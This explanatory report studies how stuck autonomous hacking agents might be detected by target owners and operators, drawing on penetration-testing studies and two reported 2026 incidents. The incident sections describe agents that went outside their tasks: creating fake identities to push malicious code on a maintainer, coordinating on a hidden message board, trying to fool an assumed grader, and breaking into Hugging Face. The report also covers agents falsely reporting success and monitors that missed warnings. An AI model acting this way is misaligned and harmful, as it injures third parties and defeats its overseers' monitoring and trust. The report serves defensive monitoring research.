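# Stalling behaviour of autonomous AI agents as a signal for monitors and defenders

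## What is a stall, and who could notice one?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools, such as a command line or a web browser. Security researchers now build agents that attack computers, mostly for penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find weak points. These agents sometimes get stuck. The owner of the system under attack, or whoever runs the agent, may be able to see what it does then. A detector that looked for stuck agents would not have to recognise the particular attack.

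*Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) gives a plain example of a stall, in which an agent was working on Bob, a practice machine with deliberate weaknesses. The agent got a foothold through a web shell, a page that runs whatever commands a visitor sends to it. It then needed root, the account with full control of a Linux system. Moving from a weak account to a stronger one is called privilege escalation. The agent had found some commands for controlling the server's web and remote-login services that might have offered a way to get root. It spent roughly six cycles of planning and action trying variations of that one idea, and never found the credentials that led to root.

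In a separate trial, on a machine called Tr0ll, the same kind of agent found a file whose name was a password, but it mistook the decoy text inside the file for the password. It then guessed at logins for about ten cycles over SSH, the usual way to access a Linux machine remotely.

Both agents combined an openly available model, Kimi K2.5, with an older version of a program called PentestGPT. PentestGPT is the harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions, memory and control loop. A person typed in the commands and passed back the results but made no decisions. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "harness" more narrowly, for the loop that calls the model and determines when to stop, and counts instructions and tool descriptions as scaffolding. The broad sense, which covers everything except the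 model, suits the study of stalls better because what an agent can remember of its failed attempts matters as much as when the loop ends. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* similarly notes that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together.

A stall is a stretch of an agent's trajectory in which the agent keeps acting but gets no closer to its goal. The trajectory, which some writers call a transcript or a trace, is the full record of a run, including the agent's actions, the results they returned, and any visible reasoning.

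Lovelace and colleagues say an agent makes no progress if it produces no new finding and tries no meaningfully different approach. Changing a username, path, word list or command option does not count as a different approach. They apply this test by reading the end of the transcript, without requiring a fixed number of cycles, and they admit that deciding whether two actions share a broader approach takes some judgement. They also reserve the word "stall" for trials that end in failure, which works for a researcher with a finished transcript. But someone watching live cannot know whether the agent will recover, so a detector has to use the wider definition, which includes stretches that an agent later gets out of.

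### What a stuck agent can do

The simplest stall is a loop, in which the agent repeats the same or nearly the same action. *PenTest2.0* (2025), which describes a system for automated privilege escalation, includes a log in which the agent sent an identical command, meant to open a root shell, on six consecutive turns about 36 seconds apart. The log marks every one as a repeat of both command and output. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a report by a network of government AI safety institutes, defines a loop as calling the same tool with exactly the same arguments for three or more consecutive turns. This definition misses near-copies. *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* (2026) uses looser categories, one for runs in which a few commands dominate, and another for runs in which the model repeats a command,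 or a slight variant, even though an earlier output already contained something it could exploit.

In a fixation, the agent varies its actions but keeps pursuing one failing idea, as in the six cycles on Bob. The password guessing on Tr0ll is a borderline case. Lovelace and colleagues call it a loop but score it as fixation, which is reasonable because an agent can try a different password each time without changing its plan.

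Agents can fixate almost anywhere. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) describes an agent that extracted password hashes (scrambled forms of passwords) from a website's database and made 47 failed attempts to crack them with various word lists and rules. It never considered a flaw in the site that would have let it log in without cracking anything. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) describes a messier run, in which an agent repeatedly launched containers (sealed-off compartments for running software) and probed credentials. It became root inside the containers but never gained verified root access to the host machine.

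An agent can also give up. Seah and colleagues count both an explicit "give up" action and a statement that the agent cannot proceed. *MazeRunner* (2026) has a category called premature abandonment, which applies only when the agent has found a workable route, and covers both halting and switching to something else before exploiting it. These behaviours can overlap. One agent in the tests by Seah and colleagues announced at turn 71 that it was giving up because the system did not respond to its tool calls, then repeated the announcement in the same words at turn 72, so it was looping as well as giving up.

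Finally, the agent may try routes outside the permitted task after the intended route fails. This is out-of-scope escalation, which differs from privilege escalation. On Bob, the assignment was to become root, so trying to do so was within scope however badly it went. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) studies out-of-scope escalation in agents with ordinary office and web tasks. It uses the term "accidental meltdown" for unsafe or harmful behaviour in response to a harmless error, with no attacker involved. Its categories include probing systems unrelated to the task, getting round access controls, and contacting third parties without authorisation.

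While they were still setting up the study, one of their agents had to fetch a text file from a researcher's website, but the file did not exist. The agent wrote a script to guess variants of the address, searched for the file through search engines and a web archive, then found the researcher's account on the code-hosting site GitHub and scraped every text file there. The agent was not repeating itself, so a detector that looked only for loops would have missed this behaviour.

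### Why only some of this makes noise

An agent's footprint is the set of traces its actions leave where a defender could record them. Its size depends largely on which machine does the work. Guessing passwords over SSH is a low-yield action, meaning it has a small chance of success, and a normally configured server logs every wrong guess. Cracking hashes is also low-yield, but an attacker who has already copied the hashes can crack them on another computer without leaving further traces on the target.

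In a second trial on Tr0ll, the agent found an address hidden in a program and mistook it for a location in memory, when it was a path on the website. It stalled, spending the rest of the run tracing the address in a debugger, a tool for examining software step by step. The agent ran its commands from a separate attack machine, so to anyone watching Tr0ll, the intruder would have appeared to leave.

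Giving up looks much the same from the outside. Out-of-scope escalation can produce a lot of visible activity, but that activity may be spread across systems with several owners, each of whom sees only a small part of it. The missing text file, for example, led to guessed addresses on one website, search engine queries and downloads from GitHub.

### The two observers

Target-side detection is done by the owner of the attacked system, who sees requests, logins, commands and traffic. Operator-side monitoring is done by whoever runs or hosts the agent. They can read the trajectory, so the same stall looks very different to them.

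| What the stuck agent does | What the target's owner can record | What the agent's operator can read |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats one failing command on the server | The command and its failure, if the server logs them | The identical calls, the identical errors, and any reasoning between them |
| Guesses SSH passwords | Failed logins, with their times and source address | The guesses, and the mistake that led to them |
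| Cracks copied hashes on its own machine | Nothing | Every attempt and every failure |
| Traces a program in a debugger on its own machine | Nothing | The commands, and the false reading behind them |
| Gives up | Activity that stops | The decision to stop, usually in words |
| Goes outside its task | Whatever touches the owner's own systems | The whole route, including the error that set it off |

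The operator's advantage is greatest where the evidence lies in the reasoning. Seah and colleagues, for example, call an agent's reasoning stagnant when two consecutive steps have a Jaccard similarity above 75%. Applied to words, this measure is the number of different words that two texts share, divided by the number of different words in both together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A target's owner has no access to A or B, and can only infer from the agent's commands that it has run out of things to try.

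But the operator may not want to help defenders. A company that deploys an agent, or a provider that hosts the model, has reasons to look for stalls. A criminal who runs an open model on private hardware is also an operator, and has a reason to fix the stall and carry on. Lovelace and colleagues ran Kimi K2.5 on ordinary university computers, so no provider could refuse a request. In a real attack run this way, the target's owner might be the only defender able to notice a stall.

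Having the record also doesn't guarantee that anyone notices the stall. After the search for the missing text file, OpenAI's service blocked the account behind the agent. One of the scraped files, a well-known AI safety test that contained requests about biological weapons, apparently triggered the block. The search itself seems to have prompted no response on the operator's side, though a reader of the trajectory would have found it odd much earlier.

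### How intrusion detection works

An intrusion detection system is software that raises an alert when activity on a network or host matches a known attack or departs from normal use. In *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems*, a bulletin of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Radack (2007) distinguishes systems that monitor network traffic from those that monitor a single host, including its logs, running processes and file changes, and says that most organisations need both. In Bob's case, a network sensor might have detected repeated requests to one odd web page, while a host sensor could have detected the web server's account trying to control system services.

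Signature-based detection compares events with a list of known patterns. NIST's glossary entry *signature* defines the term as "a recognizable, distinguishing pattern associated with an attack", such as a particular string of data in a virus. The method works well on catalogued attacks but poorly on new ones, or even on old ones with small changes. In its simplest form it also checks each event in isolation, which makes it poorly suited to catching stalls. A single wrong password is little evidence of a stall compared with a run of them, so a detector needs a rule that counts failures, such as a limit on failed logins per minute.

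Anomaly-based detection software instead builds a profile of normal activity over days or weeks, then flags large departures from it, such as an unusual number of failed logins on one host. It can catch attacks that nobody has seen before. But it also flags harmless rare events, such as a large monthly file transfer, and if an attacker increases activity slowly enough, that activity can become part of the profile. A stall also may not produce a burst of activity. The looping agent in *PenTest2.0* sent fewer than two commands a minute, a rate that would hardly stand out on a busy server, though the exact repetition might.

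These methods and the official guidance on them are much older than language-model agents. NIST published the *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007), released a draft revision in 2012, and later retired the draft without a replacement.

A honeypot is a decoy system with no legitimate users, so any contact with it is suspicious. Spitzner (2003), in *Honeypots*, points out that this keeps alerts few and valuable, but that a honeypot captures only what touches it. A stuck agent may well hit a decoy if it starts scanning the network or trying a stolen password on every machine, but it won't if it stays on one real server. Andy Smith, who heads the deception company Tracebit, warns in ITPro's *How to use cyber deception in your security strategy* that an organisation's own automated systems can still set off decoys unless someone tunes them.

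Three numbers describe how well any such detector works. The true positive rate is the share of real cases it flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags. The base rate is the share of all cases that are real. All three depend on what counts as a case (a login, a session, a day of traffic from one host), so rates for different units are not comparable. When intrusions are rare, even a small false positive rate can mean that most alerts are false. For this reason, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* treats false alarms as the factor that limits what a detection system can achieve.

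### The claim as a chain

The idea that stalls could give agents away is really four claims, and each depends on the ones before it:

1. Stuck agents behave in regular ways.
2. The behaviour leaves a footprint that a defender can record.
3. The footprint differs from harmless activity.
4. The difference persists when agents adapt, whether because someone tells them to avoid it or because training removes it.

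No published study appears to trace the whole chain from a stalled agent to an alert on a defender's screen. The available evidence covers separate parts of that chain, and evidence for one claim may not support the next. A transcript full of loops is evidence of regular behaviour, but it does not establish that the target logged anything. With the debugger on Tr0ll, for example, the behaviour was real but probably left no footprint. Tests on practice machines or cyber ranges (simulated networks for testing attack or defence) can show that a footprint exists, but these usually have few or no ordinary users, so there is little harmless activity to compare it with.

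The operator has less to infer, because the trajectory already records the agent's behaviour. The operator must still compare that behaviour with harmless activity, because an agent fixing a company's software with full permission can also run the same failing command six times.

The signal may not last for either observer, and it can fade even when an agent isn't trying to hide. To make agents better at penetration testing, Lovelace and colleagues propose, as future work, a mechanism that limits how long an agent repeats an unproductive approach and then makes it try something else. If it works, it would also remove the six cycles on Bob that a defender might have noticed.

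## What do agents do when they get stuck?

The best direct counts of stalls come from the joint test that Seah and colleagues reported in January 2026. The testers ran two openly released models, labelled Model E and Model F, on two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent finds a hidden string by breaking into a system or decoding a file. The Intercode set has 79 tasks, and the Cybench set has 40 harder ones. Each model made ten attempts at every task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) per attempt.

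A program searched the transcripts for exact loops and stagnant reasoning, and the testers also counted the runs in which the agent gave up.

| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Identical tool call, three or more turns running | 28.9% of runs | 12.4% of runs |
| Stagnant reasoning | 55.3% of runs | 3.6% of runs |
| Gave up | Under 10% of failed runs | About 40% of failed runs |
| Hit the token limit | About 81% of failed Cybench runs | 19% of failed Cybench runs |

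When Model E got stuck, it usually carried on until it ran out of tokens, while Model F often quit. Doubling the token limit to 5 million barely changed Model E's success rate, so the extra activity was mostly wasted. In one comparison covering both models, failed runs averaged 133 messages, compared with 28 for successful runs.

A small example shows how Jaccard similarity, the measure of stagnant reasoning, works. Take two invented lines of reasoning:

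- The login failed, so I will try the next password.
- The login failed again, so I will try the next password.

The first line contains nine different words, and the second contains the same nine plus one more, so J = 9/10 = 0.9. That is above the 75% threshold, so the pair counts as stagnant. If the second line were instead "That guess was wrong; another candidate might work," the lines would share no words and J would be 0, although the plan would be the same. Some of the gap between 55.3% and 3.6% may therefore reflect how much each model varies its wording.

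Counting repeated actions can also mistake progress for stalling. In one of the report's examples, an agent typed "HEAD NORTH" three times into an interactive session. That looks like a move in a text adventure, where three steps north might be real progress. *DeLoop* (2026), a study of agents that repeat themselves, avoids the problem by counting a repeated call only if it returns the same result.

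Seah and colleagues say that repetition often seems to trigger giving up in Model F: its reasoning fails, it repeats an action, and then it quits. This can't explain every case. Model F failed roughly 60% of its runs across the two sets and gave up in about 40% of those failures, or nearly a quarter of all runs. That is about twice the share of runs with an exact loop. If both figures cover the same runs, around half of the abandoned runs had no exact loop before Model F quit.

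Some of the quitting may also have been reasonable. A keyword search found signs of trouble with the test machines, such as timeouts and missing files, in 40% of Model F's failed cases and 13% of Model E's. In one task, which both models failed on all ten attempts, an agent could not download a file because the test machine could not look up the web address, so the agent would have been right to give up.

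### Counts from penetration tests

Capture-the-flag challenges are often short puzzles. For attacks on running services, the most careful count is in *From Assistant to Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026). In each of 20 tasks, the researchers told an agent to exploit a publicly catalogued vulnerability. They tested three harnesses with two OpenAI models each, and gave every combination three attempts per task, for a total of 360 runs. They read all the runs and judged 291 to be failures.

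They built their list of causes by open coding, which means reading the records and forming categories from them. Two authors labelled the failed runs independently, and a third expert helped settle disputes. A run could have several labels. On a trial set of 60 runs, the two authors' agreement about repeated mistakes had a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

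In 66.7% of the failed runs, the agent repeated a mistake, meaning that it went back to an action, assumption or strategy that had already failed in that run. In 56.0%, it drifted away from the vulnerability it was supposed to exploit. About three-quarters of the runs with drift also contained repeated mistakes. In one run, the harness rejected an edit to a script and returned an instruction not to run the same failed edit again, but the agent later did.

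In 35.7% of failed runs, Yu and colleagues also found mistakes that recurred across separate attempts at the same task. One agent attacked the wrong page of a website on its second attempt and again on its third. Yu and colleagues treat this as a weakness of memory. But they ran the attempts independently, so the repetition may be better evidence that an agent's mistakes are predictable, which would be useful for a defender to know.

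The agents reported success in 132 runs, but the audit accepted only 69 of them. In the other 63, more than a fifth of all failures, the agent had not properly achieved the success it reported. Someone watching for a stall might see nothing unusual at the end of these runs.

*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* sorts failures by whether better tools would fix them. Two researchers coded 200 failed runs, 40 from each of five systems. They put 42% down to capability gaps, such as a missing tool or a badly formed command. The other 58% were planning failures, in which the agent had what it needed but lost its way:

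- It forgot something it had found earlier (18%).
- It committed too early to one line of attack (16%).
- It got the balance between exploring and attacking wrong, often by gathering information without ever using it (12%).
- It completed separate stages but failed to join them up (12%).

Capability gaps were the main cause of stalls on web challenges that took one to three steps, while planning failures were the main cause on a simulated company network, where an attack took five to ten steps across several machines. Stalls caused by planning failures are therefore more likely in the long intrusions that a company would most want to catch.

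A smaller comparison shows how much the counts depend on the harness. In *From Capabilities to Performance*, Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025) tested six systems on tasks ranging from network scanning to attacks on company directories. They recorded "stuck in loop" at 50% for one system, AutoAttacker, and 0% for the other five. They had rebuilt AutoAttacker from its published description, so the loops could come from the original design or from their reconstruction.

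PentestGPT was one of the systems with a loop rate of 0%, yet Yu and colleagues found repeated mistakes in more than half of its failed runs. The studies used different tasks and models, and they also counted different behaviours. An agent can return to a failed idea several times without anyone describing it as stuck in a loop, so a loop rate is hard to interpret without its definition.

In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov et al., 2026), agents made most of their progress in the first 20 steps and then tended to get lost. Ten models each attempted ten practice machines three times, with a limit of 60 steps per run and credit for intermediate stages. Some agents repeated failing commands or started over several times, and others gave up early. Grok Code Fast 1 averaged 23 steps per run and MiniMax-M1 almost 60, so the models seem to differ in persistence much as Models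 E and F do. The observation about the first 20 steps comes from reading runs by hand, and the paper gives no rate for it.

### What causes a stall

The simplest explanation is that the agent no longer has a record of what it already tried. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, called its context, so the harness has to limit what it keeps. The older PentestGPT system that Lovelace and colleagues tested kept about forty messages. In its second trial on Tr0ll, the agent spent much of the run rescanning the SSH service and re-examining a network traffic capture, as if for the first time.

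Some forgetting also happens inside the model, when information is still in the context but the model uses it less reliably. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* reports a controlled test in which accuracy fell from 94% to 78% when the context was 60% full, and to 61% when it was 80% full.

*Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of data-analysis agents, separates loops caused by forgetting from loops with other causes. The harness sometimes used compaction, which replaces old parts of the record with a shorter version. Agents that tended to stop early repeated actions mainly to fetch things that compaction had dropped. But among agents that tended to answer too soon, 81% of repeated actions checked a result that was still in memory, so better storage would not have prevented them.

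Lovelace and colleagues tried to fix forgetting by giving both the older system and a newer one a running record of what the agent had already explored, but this did not improve results. This is only weak evidence against the memory explanation, because they tested the older system with the record only on a machine it could already solve, and the newer system did not repeat its exploration even without the record. In tests by Huang and colleagues, shared memory raised AutoAttacker's subtask completion rate from 25.9% to 38.2%, so adding memory can help when a harness lacks it.

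A missing stopping rule is more clearly a flaw in the harness. Huang and colleagues attribute 68% of looping failures to instructions with no explicit stop condition, 22% to modules that did not share information, and 10% to the model's bias towards repeating "safe" steps. Their category also includes runs that ended too early, so the percentages do not describe loops alone.

Ordinary programming mistakes can also leave an agent stuck in a loop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes a program that scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects for endless loops. It reported 74, of which 68 proved real. In one, the code requested a plan from a model and repeated the request whenever it could not read the answer, with no limit on retries. Most of the flaws involved unlimited retries, tool calls or messages between agents. They affected at most about 1% of the projects, so they probably explain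 few of the stalls in penetration tests, but switching to a better model may not fix the stalls they do cause.

A stopping rule can end a loop without removing the model's tendency to repeat actions. OpenHands, a harness for coding agents, flags an agent as stuck when the same action returns the same result four times in a row. *DeLoop* tested a stricter rule on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in which the harness blocked every repeated call and returned the earlier result. The model still proposed a repeated call in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the block. Further training cut this to 13.6%.

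An agent can stall because it misreads output, even when it remembers everything. On Tr0ll, the mistake about the hidden address led an agent to spend the rest of its run in a debugger. Yu and colleagues found that in 49.8% of failed runs, the agent applied a wrong test of success. In one of these runs, a server returned an error message and the agent carried on as if its command had run.

This seems to be a fault in the model, but the harness affects how much harm it does. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with the newer GPT-5.1, wrong tests of success fell from 32.1% to 6.7% of failed runs in the PentestGPT harness but rose from 80.9% to 89.6% in the EnIGMA harness. The newer system tested by Lovelace and colleagues records an observation only if the text appears word for word in real output, which stops an agent from inventing evidence but not from misunderstanding it.

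The last common explanation is early commitment to one path. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, the original PentestGPT went an average of 12.4 steps down a path before changing course. The authors argue that agents persist because they can't tell whether a path needs three more steps or thirty. Their own system, PentestGPT v2, gives each path a difficulty score:

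difficulty = 0.3H + 0.3(1 − E) + 0.2C + 0.2(1 − S)

H is the estimated number of steps remaining, scaled from 0 to 1 against the other open paths. E is the strength of the evidence for the path, C is the share of the context already used, and S is the success rate on that path so far. Suppose a path looks longer than any other (H = 1), has weak evidence (E = 0.3), and has mostly failed (S = 0.1), with the context 70% full (C = 0.7). Its difficulty is 0.3 + 0.21 + 0.14 + 0.18 = 0.83. The system drops a path if its difficulty stays above 0.8 after three attempts.

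PentestGPT v2 changed course after 5.1 steps on average. In a separate check, adding difficulty estimates to agents cut planning failures from 58% to 27%, while capability gaps stayed the same. The paper concludes that the missing estimate was the root cause. The result shows that a harness can correct much of the problem, but it doesn't prove that the problem began in the harness, because a model that judged its own prospects better might not need the estimate.

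The evidence therefore suggests that missing limits and discarded records come mainly from the harness, while misreadings and the tendency to repeat come mainly from the model. Early commitment seems to come from both. A defender may thus see the same model stall quite differently when an attacker changes the software around it.

An agent can try more varied actions and still get no closer to its goal. Seah and colleagues raised Model E's temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, from 0.55 to 1.15. The number of different tool calls rose by about 142%, but average scores fell by about 39%.

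### When more attempts succeed

Persistence is sometimes the right choice. In one test, PentestGPT v2 gained root on 12 of 13 machines. On the other, PlayerTwo, it found an undocumented game service and began sending it unusual input to look for a flaw. After three failures, it abandoned this approach because of its difficulty rule. This was the right way in, though the agent might still have failed had it continued.

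Larger token budgets give a more general test. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports tests that the institute and the security company Irregular ran on models released through November 2025. The newest models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allow, while older models gained less. Models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

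Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. At some point the budget used per success starts to rise, because much of the extra budget goes into runs where the agent has already made a fatal mistake.

This makes stalls harder to recognise while they are happening. A Model E run that had passed 2.5 million tokens was very unlikely to succeed, but a run four times as long by one of the newer models in the AISI tests might still have been on its way to a solution. A cut-off that correctly identifies a stuck agent from one generation could therefore flag a slow but successful agent from the next. A defender may not mind, since both are intruders, but the alert would no longer mean that the intruder was stuck.

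### Do newer systems stall less?

Yu and colleagues compare model generations most cleanly, because they changed the model and kept each harness the same. They ran each model 60 times in each harness. The run counts are calculated from the percentages they report.

| Harness | Failed runs with repeated mistakes, GPT-4.1 | Failed runs with repeated mistakes, GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | 29 of 56 (51.8%) | 37 of 45 (82.2%) |
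| PentestAgent | 41 of 54 (75.9%) | 16 of 41 (39.0%) |
| EnIGMA | 40 of 47 (85.1%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |
| All three | 110 of 157 (70.1%) | 84 of 134 (62.7%) |

Repeated mistakes became less common overall but rose sharply in PentestGPT. Part of the rise may be because a better model solves the easy tasks, so its remaining failures come from difficult ones, where repetition may be more likely. That can't be the full explanation, because the number of PentestGPT runs with repeated mistakes rose along with the percentage. Both models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

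Lovelace and colleagues compared an older system of theirs, which used Kimi K2.5, with a newer one, which used Claude Opus 4.8. The older system stalled in all three of its trials on the Bob and Tr0ll machines, including the run with about ten cycles of SSH guessing. The newer system solved both machines in every trial that the researchers counted. The stalls disappeared on these machines because the agent no longer got stuck, but the improvement has no single known cause, since the model, the harness and the degree of autonomy all changed together. Public solutions to these machines may also have been in the models' training data.

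Stalling returned in three exploratory runs in which Lovelace and colleagues set Claude Opus 5 against Enigma, a harder practice machine that requires a longer chain of steps. In each run, the agent used up its 60 planning decisions without getting root. It planned between 56 and 59 tasks per run, nearly all of them to gather information or test for weaknesses. It planned no actual attacks in two runs and four in the third, none of which got a foothold.

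Evidence from outside security also suggests that stalls move to longer tasks as models improve. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, GPT-5.5 looped in 22% of runs on data tasks that needed one to three steps, and in 70% of runs on tasks that needed eleven or more. The length of an earlier run on the same task was a fairly good predictor of whether an agent would loop, with an AUC of 0.79. (AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random looping run above a random run without loops.) The agent's habits in the earlier run were no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.50. These loops include agents double-checking their work, so not all of them are stalls.

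Agents show a related weakness in long coding projects. In *LoopsBench* (2026), they often fixed local problems without keeping track of an overall plan, and unfinished early work held up the later parts. The best combination of model and harness completed 25% of the tasks. (The "loop" in the title is the harness's normal control loop, not a stall.) Repeated failures can also turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). A very long run may therefore be a sign of trouble, though the AISI results show that it may also mean the agent can use the time productively.

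The Enigma runs suggest that the form of a stall changes too. The planner never set the same task twice, so there was no repetition by the strictest measure. But it returned to the machine's two exposed services 20 to 25 times per run, each time with a slightly different objective and some new evidence. Lovelace and colleagues call this over-decomposition, because the planner kept dividing the same problem into smaller parts. The agent got no closer to root, but its behaviour hardly fits their definition of a stall, which requires that the agent finds nothing new.

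Three runs on one machine are too few to establish a trend. The measure also leaves out the individual commands that carried out the planner's tasks, so the server may still have received many identical requests.

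## Do capable agents loop, or look for another way in?

In the Enigma runs, Claude Opus 5 kept returning to the same two services, but it had little else to attack. Two incidents in July 2026 involved strong agents that had a hard task and could reach other people's computers. In one, an agent in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to plant malicious code in a public software project. In the other, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. To measure the models' maximum capabilities, both testers had switched off safeguards that normally block dangerous requests.

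### The AISI test

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise comparing two cyber ranges. AISI ran seven models on them, 122 times in total. Each agent had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, and had open internet access so that it could download tools.

In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent went outside the task and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in their 44 runs. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they are not independent cases.

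That agent wrote malicious code and proposed adding it to an open-source project on GitHub through a pull request, which a human maintainer has to approve. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also considered starting again under a new identity, and it sent messages and files to other people, hoping they or their AI coding tools would run its code. An agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had set up.

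The agent kept changing its method, so it was not looping, but its aim was always to get someone to run its code. In that respect the episode partly resembles a fixation, although the agent's attempts affected strangers instead of the practice network.

AISI believes the agent did all this to complete its task. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope, and AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods. But it says this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended. Measuring the effect of the mistake would require comparing the rates of out-of-scope action in runs with and without the faulty prompt.

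Another possible explanation is that the agent thought the people were part of the test. In its incident report, AISI described the evidence as mixed and could not say when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario. If the agent did think the people were part of the test, the incident is weaker evidence of how it would treat people it knew to be real. In October, AISI published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, on why Mythos 5 targeted the open-source project.

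AISI found out on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the pull request. They had stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

An hour is a fast response, but the behaviour began on 25 July, so agents had been acting outside the task for up to three days before anyone at AISI noticed. The alert came from general network monitoring. AISI had no system designed to monitor the evaluation as it ran, but has since begun building one. The maintainer stopped the most serious attempt by reading the code and rejecting it.

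### OpenAI's agents and the impossible tasks

The second incident began with ExploitGym, a set of 898 security tasks. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known vulnerability and must exploit it to obtain a hidden string, called a flag. Some tasks are impossible as set because the vulnerability doesn't give an attacker enough control to obtain the flag.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the best account of the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, mostly by having AI agents search and label them. They warn that these helper agents made errors, some of which they may not have caught.

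The agents under test had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted and they all shared. Late on 8 July, an agent later known as PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible because the program discarded the output of the vulnerable code. The agent had noticed that others were using the same store, so it left a message there asking for ideas.

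Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on an unsanctioned message board. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The attack grew out of a misunderstanding. The agents soon worked out how to produce flags without the assigned vulnerability, but they expected a grader to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained that way. OpenAI used no such grader. Hundreds of agents then spent days looking for a way to satisfy or fool the imaginary grader, and some thought that Hugging Face might hold clues about it. Of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak, 97 were labelled as interested in information about the grader and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. An agent could have both labels. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the labels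 in detail.

On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet and shared them on the board. At 16:07 UTC on Saturday 11 July, an agent ran its first command on a Hugging Face server. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that the agents went from one compromised server process to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

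The agents often recognised that the activity was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined quickly. Wijk and colleagues found one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's servers but kept using its stolen access.

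These agents refused to take some actions that Mythos 5 took. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed it as social engineering, and the first agent dropped the plan. Blocked agents may therefore try quite different routes, which makes it hard for a defender to know where to look.

### What Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company used a language model to sort through its security records. Several signals together exposed the intrusion. The company then had AI agents analyse the log to reconstruct what happened.

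noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the main figures from the company's later reconstruction. Hugging Face recovered roughly 17,600 actions, the first at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July. That averages fewer than three actions a minute, not far above the rate of the single looping agent in *PenTest2.0*. The activity was uneven, so some periods must have been much busier, but on average the attack would not have stood out by volume on a large public platform.

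Hugging Face cut off the attackers' access on Monday 13 July, up to 46 hours after the first command ran on one of its servers. The agents did much of their work over the weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that part of the delay was in getting the signal to a responder.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board ended at the same moment, including the eleven most important coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process killed them. This left less of the attack to stop by Monday. A defender who saw the traffic fall might have concluded, probably wrongly, that the intruders had given up or got what they wanted.

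Some of the remaining agents did get stuck when they lost access. At least one met expired credentials and server errors, assumed the problem was temporary, and waited for the service to recover. It is hard for Hugging Face to tell a waiting agent from one that has left.

### What OpenAI noticed and missed

OpenAI ran the agents and was also one of their targets, since they abused its package store. It had several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face began. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission.

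On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, a series of probes that shows which network services are open. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using the package store to post messages to each other. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the store knocked it offline. An investigation then found an unauthorised user and other evidence that someone had gained administrator access. OpenAI rebuilt the store and blocked the routes it knew about, but the incident response leaders did not grasp the importance of the message board. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day.

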